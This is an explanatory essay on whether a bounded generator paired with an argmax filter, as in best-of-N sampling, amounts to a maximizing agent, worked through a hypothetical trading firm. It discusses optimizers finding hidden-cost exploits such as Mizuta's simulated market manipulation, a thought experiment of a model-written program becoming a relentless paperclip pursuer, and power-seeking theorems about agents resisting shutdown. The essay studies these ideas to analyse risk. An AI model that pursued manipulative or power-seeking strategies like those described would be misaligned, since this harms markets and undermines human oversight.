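# Whether bounded generators combined with an argmax filter constitute a maximizing agent

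## Generators, filters and the question they raise

Many AI systems find a good output by producing a large number of candidates and keeping the best one. For example, a language model writes sixteen answers to a question and a second model picks the one it rates highest, or a design program proposes thousands of shapes and a simulator ranks them. The part of the system that produces candidates, without comparing their quality, is the generator. The filter gives each candidate a numerical score and returns the one with the highest score. It is called an argmax filter because "argmax" is the mathematical term for the input at which a function reaches its maximum.

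The generator may only imitate past work, and the filter sorts a list, so neither looks much like an agent. Together, though, they regularly return outputs that score far higher than the generator's typical output. In that respect they resemble a maximizing agent, meaning a system that chooses actions because they score highest on some objective and would choose differently if the objective or the actions' effects changed. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI worry about maximizing agents in particular, so it matters whether the resemblance is superficial.

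### How the system works

The standard version is best-of-N sampling, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out for language models. Given a prompt x, the generator draws N answers y₁, …, y_N independently from its base distribution, that is, from the probabilities with which it produces each possible output. A reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer, computes a score r(x, yᵢ) for each. The system then returns

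y* = argmax r(x, yᵢ), taken over i = 1, …, N,

and throws the other answers away. The generator itself does not change, and the next prompt starts the procedure afresh. As Liu and colleagues point out, the method needs no extra training and works with almost any model.

A hypothetical trading firm uses the same procedure. It trains a model on records of its past trading, and the model proposes new strategies that resemble the old ones. The firm draws 1,000 of them, a scorer predicts the profit of each, and the firm trades on the one with the highest prediction. One in 100,000 of the strategies the model produces does serious harm, for instance by profiting in a way that pushes a fragile market towards a crash. The score measures only profit, so it does not penalize that harm.

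The numbers are invented, but the arrangement is close to current practice. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading systems built on language models, describes an approach in which a program generates variations on a strategy, tests their performance and selects among them. *QuantaAlpha* (2026) uses language models to search for "alpha factors", formulas that predict stock returns from market data. It writes the task as an argmax over a set of candidate formulas, where the quantity maximized is how well a formula fits the returns, minus a penalty.

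### Three senses of "bounded"

People who call a system of this kind "bounded" can mean quite different things.

One is limited reach, a restriction on which outputs can appear at all. The filter cannot return a strategy that the generator never proposed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that, in general, every output best-of-N returns came from the base model. This limit is seldom absolute, though, because an ordinary language model gives some positive probability to every sequence of words that its settings allow, as Wahi also notes. In practice, a bounded generator is usually one whose outputs are very likely to stay within a familiar range. The firm's model fits that description, and the harmful 1 in 100,000 falls outside the familiar range.

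Another is limited effort, a restriction on how many candidates the system draws. The chance that best-of-N finds a rare exploit (an output that scores well by taking advantage of a flaw in the score) depends on the exploit's base probability and on the number of draws. In the firm's case, a batch of 1,000 strategies contains at least one harmful strategy with probability 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or just under 1 percent. With the same generator, the probability rises to about 63 percent for 100,000 draws and to near certainty for a million. A limit on reach that holds only "with high probability" therefore gives little protection unless effort is also limited.

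The last is limited ambition, which means the system has a goal it can fully meet. A firm that wants a 5 percent return, and stops searching once it finds a strategy it expects to deliver one, is limited in this sense. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon named such behavior "satisficing". A known weakness is that a satisficing agent might build a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to clear a threshold. MIRI's *New paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, briefly describes this weakness.

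The trading firm has no threshold above which a prediction counts as good enough. It always picks the option with the highest prediction in the batch, so its filter has unlimited ambition. The question is therefore whether limits on reach and effort are enough to make such a filter safe.

### Score, true value and hidden cost

A score is an estimate, and it can differ from what the operator cares about. Liu and colleagues distinguish the true utility of an answer, which nobody observes directly, from the score that a reward model has learned to assign. The average gap between the two is a poor guide to how well selection will work, because selection returns the highest-scoring candidate, and a candidate can score highest simply by being overrated. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) therefore warns that a larger N can amplify errors in the score.

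Even so, some errors are harmless. Wahi gives the simplest case, a score that exceeds the true value by the same constant for every output. The ranking is still correct, so an argmax filter picks the best candidate. The filter can pick a worse one only if the error changes the ranking.

The most important error in the trading example is hidden cost, which is harm that an output causes but its score does not count. The scorer may predict the profit of the crash-inducing strategy exactly and still misjudge the strategy's value, because the crash also harms the firm or everyone else in the market. This can happen without anyone intending the harm, and the generator has to propose the strategy only once.

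*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) shows how this can come about in a simulated stock market with 900 ordinary traders. Mizuta searched for the most profitable sequence of 800 decisions to buy, sell or do nothing, starting from random candidates. In each of 1,500 generations, a genetic algorithm, which copies natural selection, scored 10,000 candidates by profit alone, kept the top 400, and recombined and mutated them. The winning sequence bought heavily near the start, which drove up the price. Simulated traders who follow trends then kept the price rising, and the sequence sold its shares at the top. This is market manipulation, which many countries prohibit, and Mizuta had put no trading strategy into the program.

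Mizuta ran the full search only once, so the result shows that selection by profit can find manipulation, but not how often it would. The genetic algorithm is also a stronger search than the firm's, because it builds new candidates out of earlier winners, whereas the firm draws a single batch. When Mizuta fixed the prices in advance, as a backtest on historical data does, the candidates' trades could no longer move the market, and the search found a strategy of buying shares at low prices rather than manipulation. Selection therefore favors harmful outputs only when harm goes together with a high score. If the firm's harmful strategies scored no better than the rest, the filter would pick one about as rarely as a random draw from the model would.

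The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* raised the same concern about real markets in April 2025. It described a scenario in which trading models learn that market stress brings more opportunities for profit, and then act to make stress more likely, without the human manager intending it or being aware of it. The Bank was warning about what more autonomous systems could do, and it does not report any case of this happening.

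### Quantiles and convex domains

A firm that distrusts its highest scores can use a less demanding filter. Top-quantile selection takes the best-scoring fraction q of outputs and picks one of them at random, in proportion to the base distribution. If q is 1 percent, the firm picks at random from the ten best of its 1,000 strategies. Taylor calls a system that selects this way a quantilizer, and proved an upper bound on the expected harm it can add. MIRI presents the idea as a formal version of satisficing, though a quantilizer has no fixed threshold for a good enough score. If every score in the batch doubled, the cutoff for the top 1 percent would double too.

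The firm's loss from choosing at random depends on how its payoffs are distributed. In a convex domain, payoff rises ever faster with performance, so a few extreme outcomes bring most of the return. For example, a company naming a new product comes up with dozens or hundreds of names, but it needs only one and loses almost nothing on the rest. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich observe in *The Best Idea* that in most work of this sort, an organization would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding idea than 100 merely good ones.

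Girotra and colleagues contrast innovation with manufacturing, where payoffs are not convex. A bolt that far exceeds its specification earns nothing extra, while a bad one may wreck a machine, so a manufacturer needs a hundred good bolts rather than one superb one. Trading can resemble either innovation or manufacturing. When a few strategies earn most of the money (statisticians measure how much extremes dominate with the tail index), a random choice among the top ten misses the best candidate nine times out of ten.

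The question matters in practice because a firm in a convex domain has a strong reason to want the single best candidate, and a maximizer is the obvious machine for finding it. Safety researchers distrust maximizers for a reason MIRI illustrates with a stock-market example, in which a system's only task is to win money and nothing in that task discourages it from causing a crash along the way. If a bounded generator with an argmax filter is safe, the firm can get extreme results without building a maximizer, using only an imitation of its own staff and a way to sort the results. If the combination is a maximizer, the firm has built one from parts that look harmless, probably without the precautions it would have taken had it known.

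### From generate-and-test to "tool AI"

The design is about as old as AI research. In the 1970s Simon and his colleague Allen Newell made it part of a general account of problem solving. They held that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions, and that solving it means generating something that passes the test. Chess shows why a solver needs both. A program can easily recognize checkmate and list the legal moves, but Newell and Simon knew of no generator that produced only winning moves. Chess programs therefore had to generate alternatives and evaluate them with approximate, often mistaken measures.

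This generate-and-test scheme differs from best-of-N in two ways. Simon's test has a pass mark, so the search can stop at the first candidate that passes, whereas an argmax filter must compare the whole batch. Newell and Simon also wanted generators that put promising candidates first, which moves some knowledge of the goal from the test into the generator. The firm's model has no such guidance and generates what the firm has tended to do, whether or not it is profitable.

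People began to argue publicly in 2012 about whether a search of this kind amounts to an agent. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that later became MIRI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route changes the settings and asks again.

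In Karnofsky's analysis, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given the existing data. The tool then reports the result to a user, while the agent carries out the action. Most software keeps these two steps separate, so a programmer can stop after the first. Karnofsky wrote that describing the resulting program as wanting something is "a category error". Such a program would also have no reason to deceive anyone about its results.

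Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that the inside of a powerful tool would look much like the inside of a powerful agent. Both need a model of the world, a method of finding good plans and a measure of which outcomes are good, and a mistake in any of these does damage in either design. Yudkowsky also doubted that reporting is harmless. The program has to select an explanation for any complex plan, and if it does so by predicting the effect on the reader, the report is itself an action chosen to score well. Yudkowsky added that much software acts without waiting for a person's approval, and gave as one example high-frequency trading programs, which place orders within microseconds.

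Karnofsky's distinction is real, but it concerns what happens after selection. The trading firm's filter does the same calculation whether it passes the winning strategy to a human trader or sends the orders straight to the exchange. A trader who sees the full strategy might notice the danger to the market, but the human step adds little if the trader sees only a predicted profit, which would not reveal that danger.

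The exchange leaves two questions open about systems like the firm's. First, if the generator has no goal, where in the combined system is the goal, and is the whole system an agent? Second, if only extreme outcomes are valuable, the firm has to set q small enough to reach them. Is picking at random from the top fraction q of candidates then any safer than taking the single best one?

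## The argument that the goal sits in the selection criterion

The trading firm's model only imitates old strategies, so if the combined system has a goal, the filter is the natural place to look for it. The argument that the goal is there rests on two thought experiments, each of which replaces one part of the system and leaves the other unchanged.

1. Keep the generator and change the selection criterion, and the output follows the new criterion.
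2. Keep the criterion and change the generator, and the output still ranks high on the criterion.
3. A system's goal sits in whatever part fixes the direction of its behavior across such changes.

Therefore, the goal sits in the selection criterion.

### Running the swaps on the trading firm

Suppose the firm keeps its model and its batch of 1,000 strategies but replaces the scorer. The new scorer predicts how much each strategy would lose in a bad month and ranks the smallest loss first. The firm now trades on the most cautious strategy in the batch, so it has redirected the system without retraining the model. If caution and profit are unrelated among these strategies, the old winner would rank, on average, in the middle of the new list.

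Suppose the firm goes back to the profit scorer and buys a different model, trained on a commodities trader's records. Its strategies deal in wheat and copper instead of shares, but the firm still trades on the one with the highest predicted profit.

Premise 2 is ambiguous, because "ranks high" can mean high within the new batch or high among all the strategies the firm might have used. The output always ranks high within the batch, since an argmax filter returns the top candidate it receives, but it may rank very low among all possible strategies. For example, a model that had learned from cookbooks would propose 1,000 recipes, and the highest-scoring one would earn nothing. In the second sense, premise 2 holds only for generators that already produce reasonable candidates.

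The generator also limits premise 1. Suppose the predicted returns of the model's strategies follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 1 percent. The best of 1,000 draws then averages about 8.2 percent and the worst about 1.8 percent. If a saboteur reverses the criterion so that the filter picks the lowest predicted return, the firm can still expect to make money. The output shifts toward the new criterion but cannot move far, because the model learned from strategies that were mostly profitable.

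### Veedrac's paperclip program

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 post by Veedrac on the web forum LessWrong, describes a similar division of labor. In the story, a developer builds a very capable language model that only predicts text. It has no wants, keeps no memory between queries, and cannot plan beyond the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. The developer asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the developer asks for a better way, the model answers with a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

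The developer in the story decides not to run the program. Veedrac imagines that, if it had run, the generated programs could have written further programs, which learned to recover from errors and to coordinate until together they formed a system that relentlessly pursued paperclips. Veedrac concludes, "The agent doesn't have to be the smart piece of the system." A loop of a few lines makes the system an agent, while the intelligence comes from a model that has no goals.

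Every query in this program is about staples once the developer replaces the word "paperclips" with "staples", but the program still pursues paperclips if the developer only installs another model of similar ability. The goal is therefore in a line of text. That line is not a score, because the program tries every suggestion instead of picking the best one.

Veedrac, though, is less concerned with where the goal sits than with where the danger comes from. Veedrac traces the danger to "optimality", the quality of the answers a system can find, and sees agency mainly as a way to put that quality to use. Being an agent does not make a dog dangerous, and a highly optimized system may be close to danger without being an agent. If Veedrac is right, the firm's goal could sit entirely in its scorer while most of what makes the system dangerous sits in the model.

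Readers disputed this in the comments on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*. One summarized the view as "agency is orthogonal to optimization power", meaning that a system can have much of either with little of the other, and Veedrac accepted the summary as reasonable. Another commenter called the claim clearly false under any reasonable definition of the two terms. This commenter mainly argued that an agent has to think while carrying out a plan as well as while making it, so it is misleading to picture a clever planner handing a finished plan to a simple executor. Veedrac replied that the model in the story produces each step on demand, but that thinking of a good next action is still different from taking it or wanting someone to take it.

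The firm fits the picture the commenter rejected better than Veedrac's program does, because the firm scores complete strategies before trading on any of them. But a trading strategy is usually a rule that reacts to prices, not a fixed list of orders. Once the firm adopts a strategy, the rule that the generator produced determines the trades. The generator therefore contributes some of the system's agency as well as its competence.

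Another commenter gave an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood as an example of harmless optimization, since the result is only a number on paper. Veedrac agreed that the number is safe, but said this is because the domain is too limited to leave much room for anything extreme. A search for the shortest computer program that would produce the measurement covers a far larger domain, and its best result could be dangerous. The outcome of applying a criterion therefore depends on the range of candidates it ranks, and in the firm's system the generator sets that range.

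### Retargetability

Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli gave premise 1 a formal counterpart in 2022. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing one of its parameters can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The parameter is typically a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. In an example from Alex Flint, a few changes to the memory of a vase-moving robot will make it take the vase somewhere else, whereas a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley has no comparable setting to change.

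Let f(A | θ) be the probability that a procedure with parameter θ picks an outcome from set A, and let f(B | θ) be the same for set B. In the simplest case, the procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ with the following property:

whenever f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), it is also true that f(B | φ·θ) > f(A | φ·θ).

A permutation reassigns the same utilities to different outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli considered the case where n permutations have this property and no two of them ever lead to the same reassigned utilities. They showed that, among all the permuted versions of any utility function, at least n times as many then make B more likely than A as make A more likely than B.

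Their Proposition A.11 applies this kind of result to particular ways of choosing, including quantilizing and best-of-k (the same as best-of-N). To see how it works, suppose every strategy leads the firm to hold small positions, make a huge bet on shares, or make a huge bet on bonds. Set A contains only the small positions, and set B contains the two huge bets. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Small positions get the highest utility in two of them, the middle utility in two, and the lowest in two.

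Best-of-2 draws two candidates uniformly, with replacement, from the three outcomes and returns the one with higher utility. It returns the best outcome unless both draws miss it, so with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9. It returns the worst only if both draws land on it, which has probability 1/9. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 chooses at random from the top half of the distribution. The best outcome makes up a third of the whole distribution, and therefore two-thirds of the top half, so the quantilizer chooses it with probability 2/3 and the middle outcome with probability 1/3.

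| Utility of small positions | Assignments | Argmax over all three outcomes | Best-of-2 | Quantilizer, q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 2 of 6 | 1 | 5/9 | 2/3 |
| Middle | 2 of 6 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Lowest | 2 of 6 | 0 | 1/9 | 0 |

The last three columns give the probability that the firm ends up with small positions. Under all three rules, that probability exceeds one half only in the top row. In the other four assignments, the firm is more likely to make a huge bet. The advantage is two to one because B contains two outcomes and A contains one.

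Proposition A.11 also covers satisficers and even procedures that pick the outcome with the lowest utility. A procedure can therefore respond to its utility function in the way premise 1 describes without maximizing that function. The swaps may show that the firm's goal is in the scorer, but they cannot show that the system is a maximizing agent, because a quantilizer with the same scorer would pass the same test.

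### How a bounded generator breaks the symmetry

The two-to-one result depends on uniform draws. Turner and Tadepalli define best-of-k with equally likely candidates, and they prove the quantilizing result for a uniform base distribution. A bounded generator's draws are far from uniform. Suppose the firm's model proposes small positions 98 percent of the time and each of the huge bets 1 percent of the time. With best-of-2, the firm ends up with small positions at least 96 percent of the time, even when they have the lowest utility, so the generator's proposal rates outweigh the criterion in all six assignments.

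The effect disappears as the number of draws grows. With up to 34 draws, small positions are still the more likely result in all six assignments. With 69 or more, the firm is again more likely to make a huge bet in four of the six, as it was with uniform draws. For a quantilizer, lowering the fraction q has the same effect as adding draws. Small positions are more likely in every assignment while q is above 4 percent, and huge bets are again more likely in four of the six once q falls below 2 percent.

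Only about 1 percent of the firm's actual batches contain a harmful strategy, so no selection criterion, even one that favored harm, could make the firm choose a harmful strategy more often than that.

Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their quantilizing result also holds for uneven base distributions in which every outcome in B is at least as likely as every outcome in A. A model that imitates familiar practice favors the outcomes in A instead whenever B contains the unfamiliar ones. Turner has described a similar failure in machine learning. If only two actions out of a trillion lead to an outcome, a learner that explores by trial and error will almost certainly never discover it, and changing the reward will not help. Turner also names imitation learning as a way to escape the theorems, because an imitator favors behavior it has seen.

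But Turner's warning about quantilizers also applies to best-of-N. People who use such a system want an interesting result, and they will probably keep sampling until they get one. The risk then depends on how often the interesting outputs are harmful, not on how often outputs in general are. In the example, if the firm discards small positions as too dull to trade on, every remaining candidate is a huge bet.

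### Objections to the power-seeking theorems

Turner and Tadepalli's work is one of the results known as power-seeking theorems. An agent that stays switched on can usually reach more outcomes than one that has been shut down, so staying on is optimal for most permutations of a utility function. Some researchers take this as evidence that advanced AI systems will tend to resist shutdown and accumulate resources at people's expense. If the argument is sound, a firm that can choose any criterion for its filter should worry that most criteria would select dangerous behavior.

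Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the step from permutations to behavior. The paper addresses an earlier, 2021 theorem by Turner and other colleagues, but the objection applies to any argument that counts permutations. An agent acts on the values it has, and what it would do with permuted values is little evidence of what it will do. Thorstad assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers produces a person who prefers robbery, but that does not show that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of permutations that favor a crime, but it hardly makes Thorstad more likely to commit one. Predicting an agent's behavior would require assumptions about how it acquired its values.

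Thorstad also questions what the theorem counts. Suppose a designer replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there, which would give designers an easy way to keep agents out of trouble. Alternatively, a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them about equally, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

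The same trick works on the trading example. If we divide "small positions" into small positions in shares, in bonds and in currencies, set A has three outcomes while B still has two. Five different utilities can be assigned to five outcomes in 120 ways, and 72 of these give the highest utility to a small position. Before the division, most assignments gave the highest utility to an outcome in B, yet nothing about the firm has changed.

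Another gap separates the theorem from the fear of a takeover. Thorstad points out that "power" in the 2021 theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could seek that kind of power to save the whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that highly capable agents may tend to keep their options open but doubts that this gives them a reason to disempower people. Disempowering people could close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

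In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the idea. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by a random utility function, assuming that every permutation of it is equally likely, that no utility function is ruled out, and that the agent almost certainly cares about some outcomes more than others. He proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose an option that keeps open everything the alternative does and something more. Few real choices are like this, because most open some possibilities and close others.

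For those choices, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what the agent is likely to do. The proof works with as few as three outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 60 percent, leaving the others at 20 percent each. An agent that assigns utility 1 to two of the outcomes and 0 to the third will rule out the third, for an expected utility of 1 instead of 0.8. An agent that assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the others will raise the probability of that outcome, for an expected utility of 0.6 instead of 0.5. Because the two agents prefer different options, neither option gives more power in a sense that holds for both.

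Tarsney thinks the theorems become more informative when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome is in a good position to achieve its goals, whatever they are. A model that imitates a trading firm's past practice is unlikely to propose anything that offers such a chance.

These objections do not refute premise 1, which concerns what the output depends on. Thorstad and Tarsney are asking instead which goals an agent is likely to have and what it will do if nobody knows them. The firm knows its criterion because it chose predicted profit, so it gains little from learning what most permutations of that criterion would favor. It needs to know which strategies the profit scorer ranks highest. Mizuta's simulation, in which a search for profit arrived at market manipulation, is more useful evidence about that than any count of permutations.

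### Counting the bits

Premise 3, which places the goal in whatever part fixes the direction of behavior, is harder to assess. One test is to measure how much each part of the system narrows down the output. Narrowing is usually counted in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Picking one candidate out of 1,000 narrows the output by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

The generator narrows the possible outputs far more than the filter does. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested how well four language models predict English text written in an alphabet of 93 characters, including capitals, digits and punctuation. If all 93 were equally likely, each character would carry log₂ 93, or about 6.5 bits. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports that a good model leaves 2.56 nats of uncertainty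 per token. A nat is about 1.44 bits, and a token is a word or part of a word, typically three or four characters long, so this is roughly 1 bit per character, in line with Claude Shannon's estimate for printed English. The model has excluded about 5.5 of the 6.5 bits.

A strategy that the model describes in 1,000 characters could in principle be any of 93¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, which amounts to about 6,500 bits. The model's knowledge of English removes about 5,500 of those bits, and the filter removes at most another 10. The model therefore removes about as many bits in two characters as the filter does by sorting the entire batch.

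These figures are rough because they describe ordinary text rather than trading strategies, and predictability varies with the type of text. Scheibner and colleagues found poems much harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia articles. They also found that predictions of web text keep improving as the model sees more of it, up to about 10,000 characters, so the generator's share may be even larger in long documents. No plausible correction would bring the filter's share close to the generator's. A larger batch would change little, because each doubling adds only one bit, and a batch of a million would supply only about 20.

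However, bits measure how much a part narrows the possibilities, not which ones it favors. Most of the 5,500 bits go to spelling, grammar and sense, which almost any criterion would require, whether the firm wants a profitable strategy or a cautious one. Without the generator, the firm would have to sort through something like 2⁵⁵⁰⁰ random strings to find one as plausible as the model's typical output. The generator thus supplies most of the competence, but only the filter's 10 bits depend on the score, so changing the criterion changes only what the filter selects for.

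A critic can object that the generator also fixes a direction. Replacing the firm's share-trading model with the commodities model changes almost everything about the output, while replacing the scorer only selects a different one of 1,000 similar strategies. On this comparison, Premise 3 seems to favor the generator unless "direction" means "rank on the score", in which case the premise comes close to assuming the argument's conclusion.

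A better defense of premise 3 is that goals usually explain choices among available options. Someone who always orders the cheapest dish will eat noodles in one restaurant and soup in another. The menu accounts for most of what the diner eats, but only the diner's thrift explains the choice of that dish over the others on the menu. Similarly, the criterion explains why the firm trades on one strategy and not on the other 999, so it is reasonable to say that the goal of the selection sits in the criterion.

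The generator can still contain traces of a goal. The firm's traders picked their past strategies because they expected to profit from them, and the generator produces similar strategies. In the normal-distribution example, a typical strategy already returned 5 percent, and selecting the best of 1,000 added only about 3.2 percentage points. Most of the predicted profit therefore came from the generator, which never compared strategies by their profit. Its share can grow if the firm then trains it on strategies that the filter has selected.

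### When the generator knows the criterion

So far, the generator has produced candidates without using the score. Many real systems don't separate generation from scoring this way. For example, the firm could ask a general-purpose language model for the most profitable strategies it can think of and then pass 1,000 answers to the profit scorer. The criterion would then be in both the prompt and the scorer, and premise 1 does not specify which one to change.

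Suppose the firm changes only the scorer, from profit to caution. The filter then returns the most cautious of 1,000 strategies that the model wrote to be profitable. If the firm instead changes only the prompt, the filter returns the most profitable of 1,000 strategies that the model wrote to be cautious. Both outputs are compromises, and whether the prompt or the filter has more influence depends on how far each shifts the scores. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. If the request for caution lowers the average predicted profit by 4 standard deviations, the prompt has more influence than the filter, and even the winner will look less profitable than a typical strategy did before.

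Veedrac's paperclip program is the extreme case, because its goal appears only in the prompt. A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* doubted that a model with no conception of itself would start to reason about its role in a larger agent. Veedrac answered that a prompt can describe the model as part of a system whose goal is to get paperclips. The model does not have to believe this, but to continue the text competently it must work out to some extent how such a system would decide.

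A model that does this may weigh several plans against the stated goal before it writes one down. It would then not count as a generator for this argument, because it would be comparing candidates itself. The firm can check for this by setting the batch size to one, which leaves the filter nothing to choose from. If the output still shifts when the firm changes the goal in the prompt, at least part of the direction toward the goal comes from the generator. A model that only imitates past strategies, with no goal in its prompt, would pass this test, because changing the scorer would have no effect on a batch of one.

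### When the generator cannot reach what the criterion favors

The opposite problem arises when a new criterion rewards something the generator never produces. Suppose the firm decides to protect as much forest as possible and scores each strategy by the acres it would save. Its model was trained only on share trading, so all 1,000 strategies score zero and the filter returns an arbitrary one. The new criterion has no effect on which strategy is returned, and a larger batch would not help.

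The transition between this case and the easy ones is gradual, because the rarer the favored strategies are in the model's output, the less often a batch contains one. Premise 1 therefore needs the qualification that the output follows a new criterion only as far as the generator's range and the number of draws allow.

A defender could reply that the forest-saving system has its goal and merely lacks the means to achieve it, like a person who wants to fly and flaps their arms. That may be right, but premise 1 cannot support it, because this system's behavior does not depend on the criterion. The evidence would have to come from elsewhere, for instance from connecting the same scorer to a generator that does propose buying forests. The swap argument is therefore most convincing for planners that score random sequences of actions, because their generators rule out very little in advance.

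## Whether the combined system is an agent

Even if the trading firm's goal sits in its scorer, it does not follow that the generator and the filter together form an agent. A quantilizer responds to the swaps in the same way, and so does a procedure that picks the lowest score. Decision theorists and AI researchers have more exact tests of agency. The results depend on how the firm uses the winning strategy and on what the score measures, so it helps to compare four arrangements:

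- Advice: a human trader reads the winning strategy and decides whether to use it.
- Automatic execution: the firm's software trades on the winner without asking anyone.
- Daily cycle: the software draws a new batch every morning, and the scorer learns from the latest prices and the results of earlier trades.
- Text score: the software trades on the winner, but the scorer rates only how well the proposal is written, not what the strategy would do.

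### Maximizing over a menu

In decision theory, an agent maximizes if it picks the option x with the highest utility u(x) from the menu M of available options. Whether best-of-N maximizes depends on which options count as available.

Suppose only five strategies exist, A to E, with predicted profits of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 million dollars. The firm has never done anything like A, so its model never proposes it. The batch contains all the others, and the filter returns B.

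The system maximizes over the batch but falls a million dollars short of the best of all five strategies. The firm's trading on B does not show that it prefers B to A, because the filter returns A if an employee adds A to the batch by hand. The system's choices therefore make sense as maximization only over the batch that the generator supplies.

Choosing from a limited set of options does not disqualify the system as an agent. A chess player who overlooks a winning move is still trying to win, and nobody considers every possible action before choosing one. But picking the best option from a list is too easy a test of agency, because a spreadsheet that sorts suppliers by price also passes it. All four of the firm's arrangements pass too, including the one that rewards good writing.

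### Predicting the system from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behavior. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues turned this idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

To compute it, an observer first supposes that the system pursues some utility function U, without assuming that it does so well. For each level of expected utility the system could reach, the observer works out the most random way of behaving that reaches exactly that level. This gives a family of models, from hopeless to perfect pursuit of U. The observer keeps the model π* that best predicts the system's actual decisions and compares it with blind guessing among n options:

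MEG = max over π* of E[log π*(d) − log(1/n)].

Here π*(d) is the probability the model assigns to the actual decision d, given what the system observed, and E is the average over the system's decisions. If the system makes several decisions, their contributions add up.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the measure with a mouse that can move toward a piece of cheese or away from it. If the mouse moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best model has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG measures how unlikely the behavior is to be accidental.

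In the five-strategy example, the firm always trades on B. If the observer considers only the four strategies that the generator proposes, a profit goal predicts this perfectly, and MEG reaches its maximum of log 4, or about 1.39. If the observer also counts A as an option, a profit-seeker should pick A more often than B, so the highest probability that any model in the family can assign to B is 26 percent, compared with 20 percent from guessing. MEG is then about 0.27 out of a possible 1.61. An observer who does not know which strategies the generator proposes can therefore badly underestimate how closely the filter follows the score.

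MEG also depends on how demanding the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal area without going over a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the MEG of the best policy with respect to that goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More policies do well when a goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming at it. If almost every strategy in the firm's repertoire makes money, then making money is weak evidence that the firm has a profit goal. Better evidence is that it always trades on the strategy with the highest prediction out of 1,000.

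With automatic execution, a profit goal predicts the firm's choices very well, provided the observer knows the batch. Each day adds a new decision, so the evidence accumulates. Under the advice arrangement, the answer depends on the trader. If the trader never acts on the advice, MEG with respect to profit is zero, because MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system cannot be goal-directed toward something it has no influence on.

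With the text score, MEG with respect to profit is close to zero, unless well-written proposals also happen to be profitable. Measuring how goal-directed the system is toward the text itself would be uninformative, because any system that behaves predictably looks perfectly goal-directed toward its own outputs if the set of utility functions is rich enough. MacDermott and colleagues give this as a reason not to measure a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes.

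### Whether the choice depends on its effects

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as a plug would. It is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this distinction in a causal test, under which a system is an agent if it would change its policy once made aware that its actions now affect the world differently.

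Their example is also a mouse, this time on ice. It chooses left or right, moves the way it chose with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese 70 percent of the time and choosing left 30 percent. If experimenters change the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse learns of this, it will start choosing left. It will also switch if they make the ice so slippery that it usually slips the opposite way from its choice.

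To identify the mouse's goal, the experimenters cut some of the causal links. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. The mouse does respond to changes in where the cheese is, even though nothing further depends on getting it, so getting the cheese is the goal.

The trading firm can run a similar experiment. Suppose the exchange introduces a fee that makes the current highest-scoring strategy unprofitable. The generator still proposes the same strategies, and the filter still returns the one with the highest score. Only the scorer can adjust for the fee. If the scorer is a market simulator and someone enters the fee, a different strategy scores highest. If it is a fixed program trained on old records, the firm keeps using a strategy that now loses money.

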